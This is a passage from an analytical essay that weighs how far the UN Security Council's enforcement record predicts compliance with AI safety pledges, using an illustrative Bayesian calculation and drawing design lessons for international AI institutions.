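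Researchers on peacekeeping have faced a similar problem. The UN chooses where to send peacekeepers, and if it chooses the most dangerous places, peace may often collapse even where they help. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* therefore first studies where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then tries to control for conditions that affect both where they are sent and how hard it is to keep the peace. It finds that peacekeepers make an important contribution to the stability of peace. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reports that many later studies reach similar conclusions.

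The Council authorises most UN peacekeeping missions, so a fair account of its record should include these findings. A forecaster who looks only at unmet demands leaves out one of the more successful parts of that record. Peacekeepers usually deploy with the consent of the main parties, so peacekeeping resembles a voluntary pledge more closely than a demand on a hostile government does. The comparison is limited, because a mission puts people on the ground, which no AI declaration does.

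### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forecast is right ÷ chance of it if the forecast is wrong)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that AI developers and governments will mostly break their costly pledges. She judges that the UN record, in which powerful and protected states resisted many costly demands, had a 90% chance of arising if that prediction is right and a 75% chance if it is wrong. Dividing 90 by 75 gives 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the probability rises to about 55%.

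The direct evidence about AI moves the estimate further. It includes Google's late safety report, the rewritten safety frameworks and the governments' failure to agree on thresholds. If this evidence is three times as likely under the pessimistic forecast, it raises the estimate from 50% to 75% by itself. Combined with the Security Council record, it multiplies the odds by 3.6, which gives about 78%. The Security Council record therefore adds about three percentage points for someone who already knows the AI record.

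The 0.75 is the most debatable number. It is high because the UN record would probably be much the same even if AI pledges were going to be kept. Territorial disputes, wars and the veto shaped that record, and none of them depends on how a software company treats its safety policy. The next table keeps the 0.9 and varies the 0.75.

| Chance of the UN record if AI pledges will mostly be kept | Estimate from the UN record alone | Estimate with the direct evidence |
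|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 55% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the UN record is as informative as everything known about AI pledges themselves. To accept that row, a forecaster would have to believe that powerful states would probably not have defied the Council as they did if AI developers were going to keep their burdensome promises. It is hard to see why the behaviour of states and developers would be so closely linked.

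Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent of each other, both if the forecast is right and if it is wrong. They probably overlap. If both mainly reflect the freedom of powerful actors to ignore promises, the AI record already contains most of what the UN record could add, and the combined estimate should fall between 75% and 78%.

The estimate depends more on whether rewriting a pledge counts as breaking it. A forecaster who thinks it doesn't might consider the direct evidence only 1.5 times as likely under the pessimistic forecast. Her estimate would then be 60% without the UN record and 64% with it. This choice therefore changes the estimate by about 14 points, several times as much as the UN record does.

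### Power as the common cause

Pessimists can drop the claim about legal force and keep much of their argument. They can argue that nobody can compel the most powerful actors when their central interests are at stake, and that this explains both records. Permanent members and their allies escape enforcement in the Council, and on this view leading AI powers will escape it too, whatever form their promises take.

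Chesterman observes that even in its most active years, after the Cold War, the Security Council could authorise military action only when a state was already willing to lead it. Without the support of member states, he writes, Council decisions are "little more than wishful thinking". Cai Congyan, a Chinese legal scholar whose work Chesterman reviews, sees the Council as part of power politics and dependent on its permanent members.

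Analysts of AI governance have reached similar conclusions without relying on the UN comparison. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says the United States and China are competing for technological supremacy while private companies control the most advanced models. It considers binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible", and says most international institutions lack the means to constrain the leading states and companies. Csernatoni (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, another policy institute, says the mixture of summits, declarations and voluntary commitments often looks like "governance spectacle".

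This is the best argument for the analogy, and it fits the conduct of the United States, China and Russia well. But it weakens the original prediction, because if compliance depends on power rather than legal form, AI pledges should fail about as often as equally difficult Council demands, not more often. The argument also applies only to promises that states would not keep unless forced. The Council's five permanent members have announced no nuclear test since 1996, although nobody could have forced them to stop.

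The Security Council record applies less well to companies, since a home government can compel a developer when it wants to. Chesterman points to China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2023, which wiped trillions of dollars off their share values and ended with Alibaba splitting into six units. He doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses. But their political will can change after an accident or an election, whereas a permanent member's veto stays in place.

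### Lessons for the design of AI institutions

An analogy that is weak for forecasting can still be useful for design. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. She found that the comparison gave researchers concepts for describing rivalry, warnings about failed approaches, and precedents for ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. She also reports the main objection to predicting from such history, which is that it happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one condition changed.

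The Council's record is a warning about who can block enforcement. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates can investigate violations but rely on the Council for the strongest penalties. Inspectors found that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after joining the ban, but Russian vetoes left the matter largely unresolved. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask which steps an AI institution should be able to take without the Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* goes further and recommends rules that prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves.

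The chemical weapons treaty contains one such rule. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of another member, which cannot refuse it. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty organisation's 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. A single permanent member can block action in the Security Council, but a suspected violator would need about thirty allies to block an inspection. The rule has not really been tested, because no member is known to have requested such an inspection.

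Others look to UN bodies that rely on scrutiny instead of enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* argues that people should judge the UN's new annual dialogue on AI by what follows it rather than by attendance. It suggests borrowing from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments regularly examine one another's human rights records. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) finds that the dialogue and the scientific panel already draw on UN work on cybersecurity and climate science, but notes that military AI is outside their scope. Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* is more hopeful, but suggests that the UN could at most become a starting point for enforceable legal instruments.

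Some proposed AI agreements would nevertheless include a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would approve challenge inspections, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Either country might then protect itself much as a permanent member of the Security Council does, although the two would also be expected to verify each other's compliance separately.

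An AI treaty without vetoes would be harder for the United States or China to obstruct from inside, but either might refuse to join it. That is a reason to accept the risk of obstruction that comes with vetoes. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One work Hatz reviews attributes the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. It contrasts this with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers accepted once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.
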